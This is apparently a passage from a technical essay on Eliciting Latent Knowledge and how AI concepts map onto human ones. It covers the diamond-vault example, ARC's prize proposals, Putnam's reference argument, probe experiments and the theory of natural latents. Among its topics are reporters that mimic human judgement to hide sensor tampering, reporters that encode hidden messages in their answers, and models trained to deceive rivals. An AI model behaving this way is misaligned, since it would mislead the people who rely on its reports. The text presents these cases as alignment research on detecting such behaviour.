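The builder first proposes letting a person operate the vault, tamper with it in ways that would fool other people, and then label the result truthfully. Suppose a person could find 100 software flaws in the camera, and the operator exploits flaw 9. An observer who doesn't think of flaw 9 will get the answer wrong, and so will a reporter that imitates the observer. But a reporter could instead imitate an ideally careful person who checks all 100. That reporter would get every training case right and still miss a theft that relied on physics no human knows.

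AI assistants could perhaps teach people the missing physics. The breaker replies that training a network to predict something may take much less compute than training one that can explain it. For example, a system that explained why a protein folds as it does might need far more compute than one that only predicts the fold. So the builder proposes skipping the explanations and searching directly for the changes to the human model that most improve its predictions. Ontology mismatch then becomes a problem, because the most accurate model may not have nodes for "diamond" or "robber", and people who adopted it could then label only the footage.

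The mismatch could be in basic physics, as when people think in terms of solid objects and the AI uses atoms, or people use particle physics and the AI uses string theory. Christiano and colleagues find such mismatches useful as examples but unlikely in practice. The AI might instead use high-level abstractions that people lack, such as principles about how ideas spread that let it forecast how a society will behave without representing anyone's beliefs. The AI could still predict what individuals will say, which is all a human simulator needs.

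As an example of the messy mismatches that worry them most, they point to the large language models of the time, in which researchers could recognise some computations but not many others. They couldn't tell whether finding the correspondence between two models mismatched in this way made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty of ELK.

### Penalties for the wrong reporter

If labels can't separate the two reporters, something else about them might. Developers could train the reporter to minimise

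error on the training questions + λ × cost

where the cost measures some undesirable property of the reporter and λ sets how much it matters. Since both reporters make the same errors in training, the cheaper one wins. Christiano and colleagues look for a cost that is always lower for the direct translator.

A direct translator could become more complex than a human simulator as the predictor grows. The translator should be simpler at first, because it needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms, while the simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. But that model has a fixed size, and the predictor can keep growing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the simulator takes a billion bits to describe and a translator that counts the people in a room takes a million. If the predictor switches from solid bodies to molecules, then to atoms and then to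 fields, the definition of a person gets longer each time and may eventually pass a billion bits. Christiano and colleagues admit that physics has only so many layers, but they think that translating from existing networks may already be quite complex.

Penalizing computation time might favor the translator over the simulator. To answer a question, the simulator has to work through the human's Bayes net, while the translator can look up what the predictor has already inferred. This advantage could grow as the predictor does more of the inference. However, the translator may have to search an enormous net, perhaps with 10¹³ nodes, and inference in the human's net may be easy in all of the training cases. Harder questions don't necessarily help, because neither reporter could answer some of them, such as what an encrypted message says. Christiano and colleagues thought this remedy was more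 promising than the earlier ones, because someone might still design training questions that are hard for a simulator and easy for a translator.

The predictor computes the footage last, after working out what happens to the diamond, so developers could penalise a reporter for relying on downstream variables, meaning those computed late. Suppose a robber hides a theft behind a fake screen that later rips. The translator can report the theft as soon as the predictor has computed it, but the simulator can't report it until the predictor has computed whether the screen rips on camera.

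In the counterexample, a careful robber first rigs the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether it is safe is still uncertain. A bad reporter could look for proof that either the diamond is safe or people will think so, and stop at whichever it finds first. It would answer "safe" before the translator could answer.

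A direct translator is specific to one predictor. It might check for a diamond by testing whether node 38 equals node 187, which would give nonsense in a predictor that used those nodes for something else. The simulator looks only at the footage, so it works with any predictor that represents footage in the same way. Developers could therefore penalise systems that work with many predictors. But a simulator could avoid the penalty by checking that the predictor is the expected one and giving nonsense answers if it isn't.

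Such a check has to contain a description of the predictor, but a complexity penalty doesn't rule it out if the predictor is large but simple to describe. For example, a low-level simulation of physics can have a vast number of atoms that all follow a few short laws. The simulation's size makes translation complicated, while the short laws keep the check simple, so training can favor the bad reporter even when developers combine the two penalties.

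Christiano and colleagues had more hope for comparing answers across cases. If two thefts were almost identical but only one left a visible trace of tampering, the simulator would report only that one, which would look suspicious to anyone who compared the two. To avoid this, a bad reporter would have to keep its answers consistent over a huge number of possible cases. Telling the truth might take less computation, though they couldn't show that it always would. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50%.

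### What the prize contest added

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for new proposals. According to its *ELK prize results*, ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Most entries explored ideas that ARC had already considered. The winning proposals generally overcame all the counterexamples published by then, so ARC had to find new ones, often with more pessimistic assumptions.

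Several entrants wanted to reward a reporter for giving different answers when the world differs but the footage doesn't. A simulator looks only at the footage, so it can't do this directly. But it could use the predictor's internal state as a source of randomness to pick one of the many stories that fit the footage, which would make its answers vary without making them any truer.

A more popular proposal was to reward reporters whose answers help a second AI, for example to reconstruct the predictor's internal state. Random stories would help little with that. The reporter could cheat by hiding a code in its phrasing, so some entrants restricted it to short, consistent answers. ARC replied that the reporter could still hide a code in facts that nobody can check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. Developers could exclude such irrelevant questions, but whenever tampering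 is possible, the footage also leaves some relevant facts unsettled.

Another winning idea used continuity. Suppose a robber takes one second to put a fake screen in front of the camera, then halves the time on each later attempt. On the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two frames of the video. The diamond's fate is much the same as on the ninth attempt, so a translator's answer should hardly change, but a simulator's answer flips from "stolen" to "safe". Developers could therefore penalise sudden changes in the answer, but they would need a way to measure how similar two situations are. Comparing the predictor's internal states may not work. If it stores its beliefs as sentences, for example, two states that differ only by the word "not" can describe very different worlds.

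Other entrants proposed searching the reporter for signs of a model of human reasoning. The Alignment Research Center objected that a reporter's human model could be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody could recognise or reuse it. This is possible in principle, but it seems a strange result of training unless the penalty itself encourages it. The counterexamples rule out guarantees but provide much less evidence about which reporter ordinary training would find.

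### Interpretations that make the teacher right

A more basic objection comes from logic. Suppose developers could guarantee that the reporter is a translator of some kind, meaning that it matches words to parts of the predictor and says "yes" only when the resulting statement is true of the predictor's state. The teacher's answers would still be the only evidence for how to match the words, and many different matchings can make the same answers true.

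The philosopher Hilary Putnam made a similar argument about human language. He presented it in a 1978 book as part of an attack on "metaphysical realism", and the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The incoherence of metaphysical realism* traces how he developed it in 1980 and 1981. One version relies on permutations. Take any one-to-one rearrangement *p* of the things in the world. If a name *a* used to refer to *x*, let it now refer to *p*(*x*). If a predicate *F* used to apply to *x*, let it now apply to *p*(*x*). Then

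*F*(*a*) is true under the new interpretation exactly when it was true under the old one

For example, suppose a diamond is in the vault and an egg is in the kitchen, and *p* swaps the diamond and the egg. "The diamond" now refers to the egg, and "is in the vault" applies to whatever *p* substitutes for the things in the vault, which include the egg. "The diamond is in the vault" is still true, but it is now about an egg in a kitchen. A list of true sentences, however long, therefore can't settle what the words refer to.

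A complete swap like this would do the vault's owner no harm, because every sentence keeps its truth value and the answers to all yes-or-no questions stay the same. The danger is that a reporter's interpretation has to fit only the training answers and is unconstrained on other questions. Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem implies that any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic, the standard logic of names and predicates, is true under some interpretation. When the robber leaves a glass copy of the diamond, the teacher would say that the diamond is in the vault, which is consistent with the teacher's other beliefs. A reporter could predict that answer and then construct an interpretation that makes it true, as long as the predictor has enough distinct parts to serve as referents. This reporter would count as a translator but be as useless as a simulator.

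If the predictor models the people watching the footage, the reporter might not need to construct anything, because it could match "the diamond is in the vault" to the part of that model that represents their belief that the diamond is there.

More data and a preference for simple interpretations would remove many of these alternatives, since few things in the world have exactly the same structure. But relying on simplicity brings back the problem that the intended interpretation is complicated if the predictor is large enough.

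Philosophers have looked for something besides true sentences to fix what words refer to. One candidate is causation, so that "diamond" refers to whatever causes people to use the word. Putnam replied that this only adds another sentence, whose words are also open to reinterpretation. David Lewis's reply to Putnam, in *Putnam's Paradox*, is probably the best known. Lewis accepted that Putnam's argument refutes "global descriptivism", the view that all words get their reference at once from the theory that contains them. But he argued that a constraint on reference works by being satisfied, whether or not anyone's theory describes it correctly. He proposed that some classes of things are more natural than others, and so are better candidates for what a word refers to.

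*ELK Thought Dump* connects the problem to the "radical interpreter", an imaginary being from philosophy who knows every fact needed to interpret a language but doesn't yet understand it. This being would know where the diamond is, while the developers in ELK don't. But the developers can examine every number inside the predictor, and a person trying to understand a foreign speaker can't usually examine the speaker's brain this way.

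In one proposed solution, developers would ask experts in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs, what a given part of the predictor represents. They would train the reporter to match the experts' answers, first for small parts and then for larger ones. They would also track how the predictor's parts develop during training. For example, when they train it on pictures of cats, they could watch for a new part that responds to cats and keep track of it as the network changes. Similarly, people know what "Neptune" refers to through a chain of speakers going back to the planet's naming in 1846.

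This seems the right kind of answer, because it adds facts about the network instead of more sentences for the reporter to reinterpret. But it depends heavily on the experts, since the reporter will learn their mistakes. A sudden reorganisation of the network could also break the chain. Even a correct interpretation may leave out something important. In 1763, nobody knew that "jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If an AI planned to turn a lump of jadeite into nephrite, a faithful translator would tell an owner from that time that the jade was still in the vault. At best, it could add that the answer omits a difference the owner has no word for.

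### Where information about values would come from

A method that found the right correspondence automatically might have to include knowledge of what people value. A reporter is *conservative* if it never outputs "yes" when the true answer is "no", and *helpful* if it correctly outputs "yes" in at least one case beyond those that people can already label. Suppose a method finds a conservative and helpful reporter whenever the predictor has computed something that makes this possible. People can add the newly answered cases to the training data, train another predictor on different data, and run the method again. If a suitable predictor always exists, this process could continue until it has answered every case.

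Some of those cases depend on what people care about. Imagine that a surgical robot turns someone's pet dog into its mirror image, down to the molecules. All its organs work, but it can't digest any food on Earth, so it will starve. The owner would discover the problem by asking whether the dog could eat, but an owner who asked only whether it was healthy would be relying on the reporter not to count such a dog as healthy. Yet a mirror-image diamond still serves every purpose its owner has for it, and a dog that has only been turned around is fine. The training labels were about plain facts, so it is hard to see how the reporter could have learned which changes matter for dogs and which for diamonds.

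Instead of answering every question, the reporter could say "ambiguous" in strange cases, and the AI could look for plans that clearly keep the diamond safe. Christiano and colleagues likewise limit their problem to plain questions with unambiguous answers. This would handle a diamond that someone takes apart atom by atom and rebuilds. It is less convincing for the dog, because the reporter needs to know something about why people keep dogs to recognise that mirroring the dog makes "healthy" ambiguous but rotating it doesn't.

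The argument does not prove that automatic methods are impossible. The process might add one case at a time and never get far. The argument also relies heavily on the assumption that a suitable predictor always exists. This is plausible for ordinary facts, but for a question like whether carbon-14 counts as diamond, it comes close to assuming that some network has already computed what people would want. The argument is strongest as a warning not to expect factual labels alone to settle such questions.

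### Early experiments

Researchers have tested simplified versions of these reporters on language models. They often report AUROC, the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1.

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turns the vault into short Python programs. Each program starts with a "Diamond" object in a list, and a "protector" and a "robber" then change the list. Three measurements check for something as shiny as a diamond, something as hard as a diamond, and the word "Diamond" in the list's printed contents. For example, a robber might leave a hard rock behind, which passes the hardness check, while other code makes the list always print "Diamond".

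The training set had 5,000 trusted programs without tampering and 20,000 untrusted ones. In 10% of the untrusted programs, all three measurements were positive but the diamond was gone. The task was to turn a model that predicted the measurements into one that detected the diamond, without true labels for the untrusted programs. On most of the study's four datasets, Roger and colleagues' methods beat simple baselines but fell short of the best possible performance.

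Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained eight models on each of 12 datasets. The models answered correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and made systematic mistakes when the name was "Bob". When checking addition, for instance, a model given a "Bob" prompt accepted a sum if its first digit was one too high. The researchers then used only the "Alice" prompts to fit *probes*, simple formulas that estimate the right answer from a network's internal activity, and tested them on the "Bob" prompts.

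Most probes followed the truth, whereas a probe that had learned what the model would output should have followed Bob's mistakes. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance, and 75% when the researchers fitted it to easy questions and tested it on hard ones. Methods that used no labels recovered only 15% and 36% of the gap on Bob's hard questions when fitted to all the prompts together. A separate detector, which looked for unusual internal activity, distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95.

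The probes worked best in the middle layers of the network and less predictably near the output. This fits ARC's idea of penalising dependence on downstream variables. However, these models had learned Bob's errors in a brief extra round of training, and people can easily state what makes a sum correct. The experiments show that a network can keep a familiar fact separate from its output, but not how to find a concept that the network represents in an unfamiliar way.

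### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

Some later results were also encouraging. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes for truth generalised reasonably well from limited supervision. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tested a method that uses no human labels. It searches for a set of logically consistent answers that the model can predict from one another. On a task where people are right about 60% of the time, it reached 80% accuracy, as good as training on the correct answers.

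The same study included a task designed to be impossible. The researchers decided that poems mentioning the sun were better, then asked a model to choose the better of two poems without telling it this preference. Their method did no better than guessing. The model had a concept of the sun, but nothing connected it to "better". The method finds a distinction the model already makes readily, which may not be the one people have in mind. This is the experimental result closest to the logical objection, and even a perfectly consistent set of answers didn't help.

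Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, looked at what happens when another distinction is more prominent than truth. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small open model, pairs of solutions to maths problems, one right and one wrong. In some tests, the prompt said that a character agreed with one solution, chosen at random. This reduced the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. For most methods, adding punctuation to one solution changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense changed accuracy by less than 2.

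When tested on whether politicians' statements and similar claims were factually correct, most methods gave answers that matched the claims' political leaning better than their accuracy. Combining several methods helped only sometimes. The one notable success was a probe fitted only to simple statements about which number is larger. It distinguished malicious computer commands from safe ones with an AUROC of 0.87 in the 70B version of the model, but only 0.67 in the 8B version.

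Canavan and colleagues also mixed the maths problems with political value judgements, which have no agreed answer. A good reporter would be confident about the maths and unsure about the politics. The methods without full supervision were about as confident about both, even when they ranked the maths solutions well. This is a problem for the plan to have a reporter say "ambiguous" whenever a question has no clear answer, at least with the methods available so far.

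*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) describes the closest experimental match to the translator and the simulator. A language model's prompt contains a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and reverse for a rival. The expected answer always matches the truth with an ally and is always its opposite with a rival, so a probe fitted only to conversations with an ally could be tracking either the truth or the expected answer.

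Jayabahu rewarded the model Gemma-2-9B until it gave the false answer in every rival test. The true bit was still present at the network's final layer, where a probe fitted to both ally and rival conversations scored 1.000. A probe fitted only to ally conversations scored 0.006 on rival ones, so it was almost perfectly backwards. That score alone could easily lead someone to conclude that the model had learned to hide the truth.

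In another test, with Llama 3.1 8B, two probes were perfectly accurate on ally conversations that neither had seen before, but on the same set of rival conversations, one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986. Checking the probes on cases where people already know the answer would not have shown which one to trust.

The better probe in the Gemma experiment used true labels for the rival conversations, which developers wouldn't have when an AI fools them. Reading from earlier layers is more practical and may help a good deal. In the models where the ally probe ended up backwards, the same kind of probe had scored 1.000 at earlier layers, and Mallen and colleagues' probes also did best before the final layers. But the careful robber example shows why reading from earlier layers can't be a guarantee.

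The secret bit was also written in the prompt, so the probe may just have found a stored copy of it. Jayabahu tried versions in which the model had to infer the bit, as it would a latent variable, but none of the models tested this way reliably deceived rivals.

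## Conditions under which translation is guaranteed

For some concepts, a correct translation between two models always exists, even if the models work very differently inside. This is surprising given Quine's point about models with identical predictions, since only one of the two forest nets had a variable for disease. In practice, minds seem to converge a good deal. Wentworth and Lorell mention that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have picked out nearly all the likely meanings before hearing the word. Their theorem gives the exact condition under which one agent can be sure that its latent variable is a function of another agent's.

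### Mediation and redundancy

Suppose a ranger and an AI both predict two observables, *X*₁ and *X*₂, such as reports on the northern and southern halves of a stand of trees. The theorem assumes that they agree on the probability of every combination of *X*₁ and *X*₂. Their latent variables, *L* for the ranger and *M* for the AI, can be completely different.

Each latent has to explain the whole connection between the observables. Wentworth and Lorell call this *mediation*, and for *L* it means that

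P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | *L*) = P(*X*₁ | *L*) × P(*X*₂ | *L*)

Someone who knows *L* therefore learns nothing about one half of the stand from the report on the other half. Disease had this property in the first forest net.

The second condition, *redundancy*, is that either observable alone is enough to work out the latent:

*L* = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂)

For example, almost any small patch of a bicycle in a photograph shows the bicycle's colour. A *natural latent* satisfies both mediation and redundancy.

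Real observations rarely remove all uncertainty, so Wentworth and Lorell measure what remains with *conditional entropy*. H(*L* | *X*₁) is the average number of bits still needed to specify *L* after seeing *X*₁. It is 0 if *X*₁ determines *L*, and 1 if *L* still has two equally likely values.

Disease fails the redundancy condition in the original net. Before any observation, a 10% chance of disease amounts to 0.47 bits of uncertainty. On average, the satellite image reduces this only to 0.36 bits, and the ranger's report to 0.26. But suppose ten rangers inspect each half of the stand, with the same error rates as before and independent errors. The ten reports from either half then leave only about 0.0015 bits, so disease is very nearly a natural latent over the two groups of reports. Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping observations like this because their error bounds get worse as the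 number of separate observables grows.

### Why a natural latent can be translated

Suppose *L* satisfies redundancy and the AI's latent *M* satisfies mediation. Pick any value *m* of *M*. Given *m*, the two observables are independent, so *f*₁(*X*₁) and *f*₂(*X*₂) are independent as well. But both of them equal *L*, so they always agree. Two independent quantities can always agree only if neither of them varies. If *L* were "diseased" with probability *p* given *m*, the two would disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is zero only when *p* is 0 or 1. Each value of *M* therefore fixes the value of *L*, which means that a translation map exists:

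*L* = φ(*M*)

With small errors, φ is nearly exact. Let ε₁ and ε₂ be the uncertainty about *L* that each observable leaves, and let ε₀ be the number of bits that one observable still gives about the other when *M* is known. Then

H(*L* | *M*) ≤ ε₀ + ε₁ + ε₂

In the example with twenty rangers, any *M* that fully explains why the two groups' reports agree determines disease to within about 0.003 bits.

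The second half of the theorem is that only natural latents come with this guarantee. The ranger wants *L* to be a function of *M* whichever *M* the AI uses. The AI could use *X*₁ itself, which satisfies mediation because *X*₂ adds no information about *X*₁ once *X*₁ is known. So *L* has to be a function of *X*₁. The AI could also use *X*₂, so *L* has to be a function of *X*₂ too. *L* therefore satisfies redundancy, and it already satisfied mediation, so it is a natural latent.

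The second forest net is an example of this, because its only explanation of the link between image and report is the image itself. Disease isn't a function of the image, so the translation fails.

Two people with natural latents over the same observables can each translate the other's, because the argument works in both directions. Wentworth and Lorell expect many kinds of minds to find these variables, which seems plausible but isn't part of the proof. A natural latent is the smallest variable that explains the whole connection between the observables, so it would suit a system that can pass only a little information between its parts. It is also the largest variable that can be determined from each observable alone, which would suit a system that can't rely on any single input.

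### Coins, gases and changes of theory

In an example from Wentworth and Lorell, Carol has a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times and finds the median, which is whichever side came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The flips are independent given the bias, so the bias satisfies mediation exactly. The median of the first batch is almost redundant, since Carol can compute it from the first batch and can usually guess it from the second.

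The remaining uncertainty, computed with a short program, is 0.058 bits. As a rough check, a thousand flips give the bias to within about 0.03, so Carol will be unsure of the other median mainly when the coin is within 0.03 of fair. About 6% of coins are that close, and for those she lacks nearly a full bit, so the average over all coins is about 0.06 bits. By the theorem, the bias determines the median to within 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Wentworth and Lorell note that a more careful version of the proof halves this bound to 0.058 bits, because one of the two redundancy errors is zero.

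This translation works only from the bias to the median, because the median gives little information about the bias. The median also doesn't fully explain the connection between the batches. If the first batch has 900 heads, the second will probably have about 900 too, but the median shows only that there are more heads than tails. The median is therefore not a natural latent, but it is still covered by the first half of the theorem, which requires only that one latent satisfy redundancy and another satisfy mediation.

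In a gas at equilibrium, temperature is very nearly a natural latent. Any chunk of the gas large enough to measure gives almost the same temperature, and given that temperature, the molecules in well-separated chunks move almost independently. Any theory that makes the same predictions about two chunks and fully explains why they are alike must therefore contain enough information to calculate the temperature, even if temperature is not one of its variables. This would help de Blanc's agent, which had to keep a region at a fixed temperature while it replaced its physics. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use the same test to check which of their concepts will carry over to a future theory.

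### What noise does to a shared concept

An exact natural latent exists only if the observables are independent apart from some fact that can always be determined from either one alone. Suppose a dealer tosses a coin to decide whether to give two players a card each from separate red packs or separate blue packs. The colour is an exact natural latent, because each player can see it on their own card and, once they know it, can learn nothing about the other card's number from their own. If the dealer occasionally gave the players different colours, neither could be certain of the other's colour, and there would be no exact natural latent.

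*Two Classical Answers to "What do Two Variables Share?"*, a post from June 2026, shows how fragile this guarantee is. In its example, one observer sees a random bit and the other sees a perfect copy. If the copy is replaced with a fresh random bit 1% of the time, the two bits still share 0.955 bits of information, but the largest variable that both observers can read with certainty drops from 1 bit to 0.

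The post connects natural latents to two older measures of what two variables have in common. In 1973, Péter Gács and János Körner measured the largest variable that can be read from either one alone. In 1975, Aaron Wyner measured the simplest variable that explains all of their correlation. An exact natural latent exists only when the two measures are equal. For a bit and a copy that is wrong 10% of the time, the first measure is 0 and the second is 0.873 bits, while their mutual information is 0.531 bits.

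Real concepts will therefore be approximate, and a July 2026 follow-up, *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices*, calculates how good the approximation can be when the two observables are jointly Gaussian. If a latent has to explain the whole correlation, an observer who sees only one observable lacks some information about the latent that the other would supply. This gap grows towards half a bit as the observables become more alike, and disappears only when they are identical. If the latent can leave some of the correlation unexplained, the best balance has an error of about 0.2 bits on each condition.

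In the coin example, the half bit comes from a second batch of flips that doubles Carol's data. This halves the variance of her estimate of the bias, which gives her half a bit of information however many flips she started with. Her first 1,000 flips already gave her about 4.4 bits, so missing out on another half bit is a modest loss. The post concludes that a person and an AI with different views of the world never hold exactly the same concept, and that the useful question is how large the difference is for the concepts people care about.

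Other work concerns latents that nobody can read exactly. The temperature of a bathroom may explain both a foggy mirror and goose pimples, but neither reveals the exact temperature. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that there is always a coarser variable, such as "cold enough to fog the mirror", that can be read almost exactly from each observable. They published a proof in *Stochastic natural latent implies deterministic natural latent*, but one step was invalid. In *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, Lorell (2025) credits Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood with finding that a supporting result was wrong, and proves a replacement that uses a different measure of error. Wentworth and Lorell announced a new proof of the conjecture a year after the original. The translation theorem doesn't depend on the faulty step.

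### Agents that only nearly agree

The theorem tolerates small errors in mediation and redundancy, but not in the assumption that both agents make the same predictions. Wentworth and Lorell gave a counterexample in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024).

In a hypothetical example, two agents disagree about a cable that carries a million random bits. The first is almost certain that the cable works and its output equals its input. The second is almost certain that it is broken and its output is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's theory a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in 10¹⁵. The first agent's natural latent is the million-bit message, while the second's is empty because there is no connection between input and output to explain. Each latent satisfies the conditions to within about a billionth of a bit. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the agents' predictions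 is only about 50 bits, but their latents differ by a million bits.

Some commenters thought that a little new information should be able to change an agent's ontology a lot. A short scientific paper can settle which of two theories of the brain is right, and its readers may then divide up the brain quite differently. Another commenter doubted that somewhat different training data would ever lead one agent to believe that a cable works and another to believe that it is broken. Wentworth and Lorell later proved a bound for one particular way of constructing latents, but the bound weakens as the number of observables grows, and they called it mediocre.

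The assumption is awkward for alignment because people want an AI partly because it predicts better than they do. The theorem doesn't require agreement about everything, though. A ranger and an AI could disagree about next year's weather and still agree on how often reports from the two halves of a stand match.

### What the guarantee gives for values

The proof that φ exists suggests how to construct it but does not supply it. Given a state *m* of the AI's latent, the AI's model generates a report that could accompany *m*, and the ranger judges from the report whether the stand is diseased. For an exact natural latent, every report that could accompany *m* gives the same answer. But someone first has to find *M* inside the AI, and Wentworth and Lorell also leave open how to work out which words refer to natural latents over which parts of the world. Putnam's permutations suggest that true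 sentences may not be enough to determine this.

The recipe works only because the ranger can judge correctly from the report. In the vault example, the human simulator likewise answers as a person judging from the footage would. For a natural latent over the footage, it would give the same answers as the direct translator, because people who saw the footage would be right. But if a robber may have left a glass copy, the footage doesn't settle where the diamond is, so the diamond's location isn't a natural latent over the footage. The guarantee therefore covers what people could check for themselves, but not the cases where appearances mislead, which ELK was meant to solve.

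The guarantee could save people a great deal of checking. In the discussion of Wentworth and Lorell's paper, a commenter suggested sending an AI to learn about things that people haven't observed yet. If people and the AI had agreed beforehand on what it might find, people could work out the variable they cared about from the AI's latent, without making the observations themselves. The commenter added that people often care about things that ordinary sensors don't determine. The reply was that the guarantee isn't robust if the agreement is only approximate, although a version of the theory based on the lengths of computer programs partly avoids this problem.

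Whether a valued thing is a natural latent depends on what someone can observe. The health of a forest is probably close to being one, since so many trees show it. Whether two sisters inherited equal amounts is a harder case, because neither sister's bank statement alone reveals it. The names on Wentworth's interstellar plaque may leave no evidence on Earth.

*A Test Suite for Concepts*, from June 2026, makes the related criticism that Wentworth and Lorell's examples are mostly gases, dogs, teacups and biased coins, and rarely friendship, loyalty or goodness, which matter more for alignment. The post proposes a list of test cases ranging from balls and oranges to monogamy and consciousness. It proves nothing about these cases, so it identifies missing evidence without changing the theorem.

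Its commenters suggested harder cases. One worried that chairs have nothing in common except that one person can sit on them. Another proposed honesty. Few people would call it dishonest to deceive ants with a poisoned trap, perhaps because nobody thinks of ants as partners in communication, and a superintelligent AI might think of people the same way. A third argued that words such as "honesty" and "pest" include a judgement about whether the thing is good. If so, an AI could agree with people about every observable fact of a wartime ambush and still have no reason to agree with them about whether it was dishonest.

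Even a concept that passes every test can still fail once the AI acts on the world. The errors in the theorem are averages over the situations that the agents currently expect, and the AI's actions change which situations occur. Suppose the AI discovers a sealant that closes the holes in diseased bark. All twenty rangers will then report healthy trees in a sealed stand, so their reports will still agree but will no longer reveal disease. If sealed stands were extremely rare before, they would have added almost nothing to the measured error.

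Entropy also doesn't measure how much a wrong guess matters. Suppose that in a state with a probability of 0.001, *M* leaves a yes-or-no latent completely undetermined. This adds only 0.001 × 1 = 0.001 bits to H(*L* | *M*). If a wrong guess in that state loses a million points of utility, the expected loss from guessing is 0.001 × 0.5 × 1,000,000 = 500 points. An AI that steered the world into that state would raise the uncertainty to one bit and the expected loss to 500,000 points. The average error in Carol's coin example has the same weakness. Its 0.058 bits come almost entirely from nearly fair coins, and someone who wanted to mislead her would choose one of those.

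The theorem could apply again in the changed world, but only if both agents agreed on its observables and the old concept satisfied both conditions there. This may not matter much for an AI that only answers questions about ordinary forests, but it matters more for one that searches through millions of plans, because the search may favour states where the translation is wrong.

### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation*, published in 2025, reaches a similar result for a whole system of concepts. In *Condensation* (2025), Demski explains it with the analogy of an information desk. Clerks keep notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks several questions at once, a clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The best set of notebooks leaves the clerks the least to fetch.

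Kirchner (2026), in *Elementary Condensation*, gives a small example. A coin toss picks a topic, animals or tools. Each of three words is then one of two from that topic, "cat" or "dog" for animals and "hammer" or "saw" for tools. The choice of topic takes one bit, and so does the choice of each word. The first two words therefore contain three bits of information. The cost of asking for them depends on how the clerks organise the notebooks:

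| Notebooks | Cost of asking for words 1 and 2 |
|---|---|
| One for each whole word | 4 bits |
| One for the topic, tagged with all three words, and one for each choice within the topic | 3 bits |
| The same, but with the topic tagged only with words 2 and 3 | 4 bits |

With the first and third systems, a clerk asked about words 1 and 2 has to read the topic twice. In the third, word 1 needs its own copy of the topic, because a clerk asked only about word 1 wouldn't fetch the topic notebook.

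A condensation is *perfect* if the amount one must read to answer any possible set of questions exactly equals the amount of information in the answers. This requires the same redundancy condition as before: anyone can work out the contents of a notebook from any single item in its tags, as they can work out the topic from any one word. Eisenstat proved that if two condensations of the same data are perfect, any notebook in one, together with every notebook whose tags include all of its tags and more, contains the same information as the corresponding collection in the other.

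In *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents*, Gillen and Chiang (2026) proved that the agreement between natural latents is a special case of the agreement that condensation guarantees, with only one shared concept. Condensation is more realistic because it allows concepts at several levels, such as a climate that affects every forest and a disease that affects one stand. Its guarantee for each concept is weaker, because a concept in one model may be spread over the corresponding concept in the other model and those above it.

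In *Research directions in condensation* (2026), Eisenstat considers models that are close to perfect but not exactly so. If the concepts in both models apply to clearly different sets of observations, they should match one to one. Otherwise, a small set of concepts in one model determines each concept in the other. For example, two people might summarise the same wandering path by recording its position at different times. No entry in one record matches an entry in the other, but a few entries from one are enough to estimate any entry in the other fairly well. A translation map could still use this looser correspondence, but it would have to combine several of the AI's variables for each human one.

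Trees are a difficult case for the one-to-one version, which requires that an observer can infer the general shape of a tree without the observations that reveal one particular branch. If the branch is large, leaving out those observations also leaves the shape of the tree uncertain. Eisenstat says the theory needs less artificial examples than the current ones, which include sums of dice rolls.

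Some data have no good condensation. One example is the results of two fair coin tosses, together with whether they match. Any two of these three facts determine the third, but any two are also independent, so no single fact gives any information about another. Demski notes that perfect condensation isn't always possible, even approximately. He also thinks that the rule for fetching notebooks is artificial and that the theory is incomplete as a model of thought because it doesn't account for the amount of computation required.

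Kirchner points out that Eisenstat's paper describes a good set of concepts but gives no algorithm for finding one. He tried the scoring rule on features extracted from small language models. On artificial data with seven known concepts, a sparse autoencoder, a common tool for finding such features, got 86% of the way to the best possible score. It did worse than a simpler method when the shared concept was which of 50 words had come first, because it split that concept into separate yes-or-no features. Kirchner didn't test whether two good sets of features agree with each other, so the theory's central claim is still untested on real networks.

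### Other accounts of shared concepts

*Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) starts from the fact that concepts split, merge and change their names as explanations improve. It uses algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the lengths of computer programs. It looks for concepts that one agent could reproduce from another with very little communication. This would suit cases like "jade", where a discovery divided a concept in two. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem holds the predictions fixed, so it doesn't describe what happens to a concept when new evidence changes those predictions.

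*Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (2025) gives a different kind of guarantee. Under certain conditions, a learner can use observations alone to recover the hidden variables that generated them, without assuming a particular form for the generating process. The recovered variables are in an unknown order, and each may be on a different scale. For the forest, a learner might recover rainfall and disease without knowing which is which, and high values of the disease variable might mean healthy trees. A few stands that rangers had already tested could show which variable is disease and whether high values mean sick or healthy trees.

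## Inferring a person's concepts together with their values

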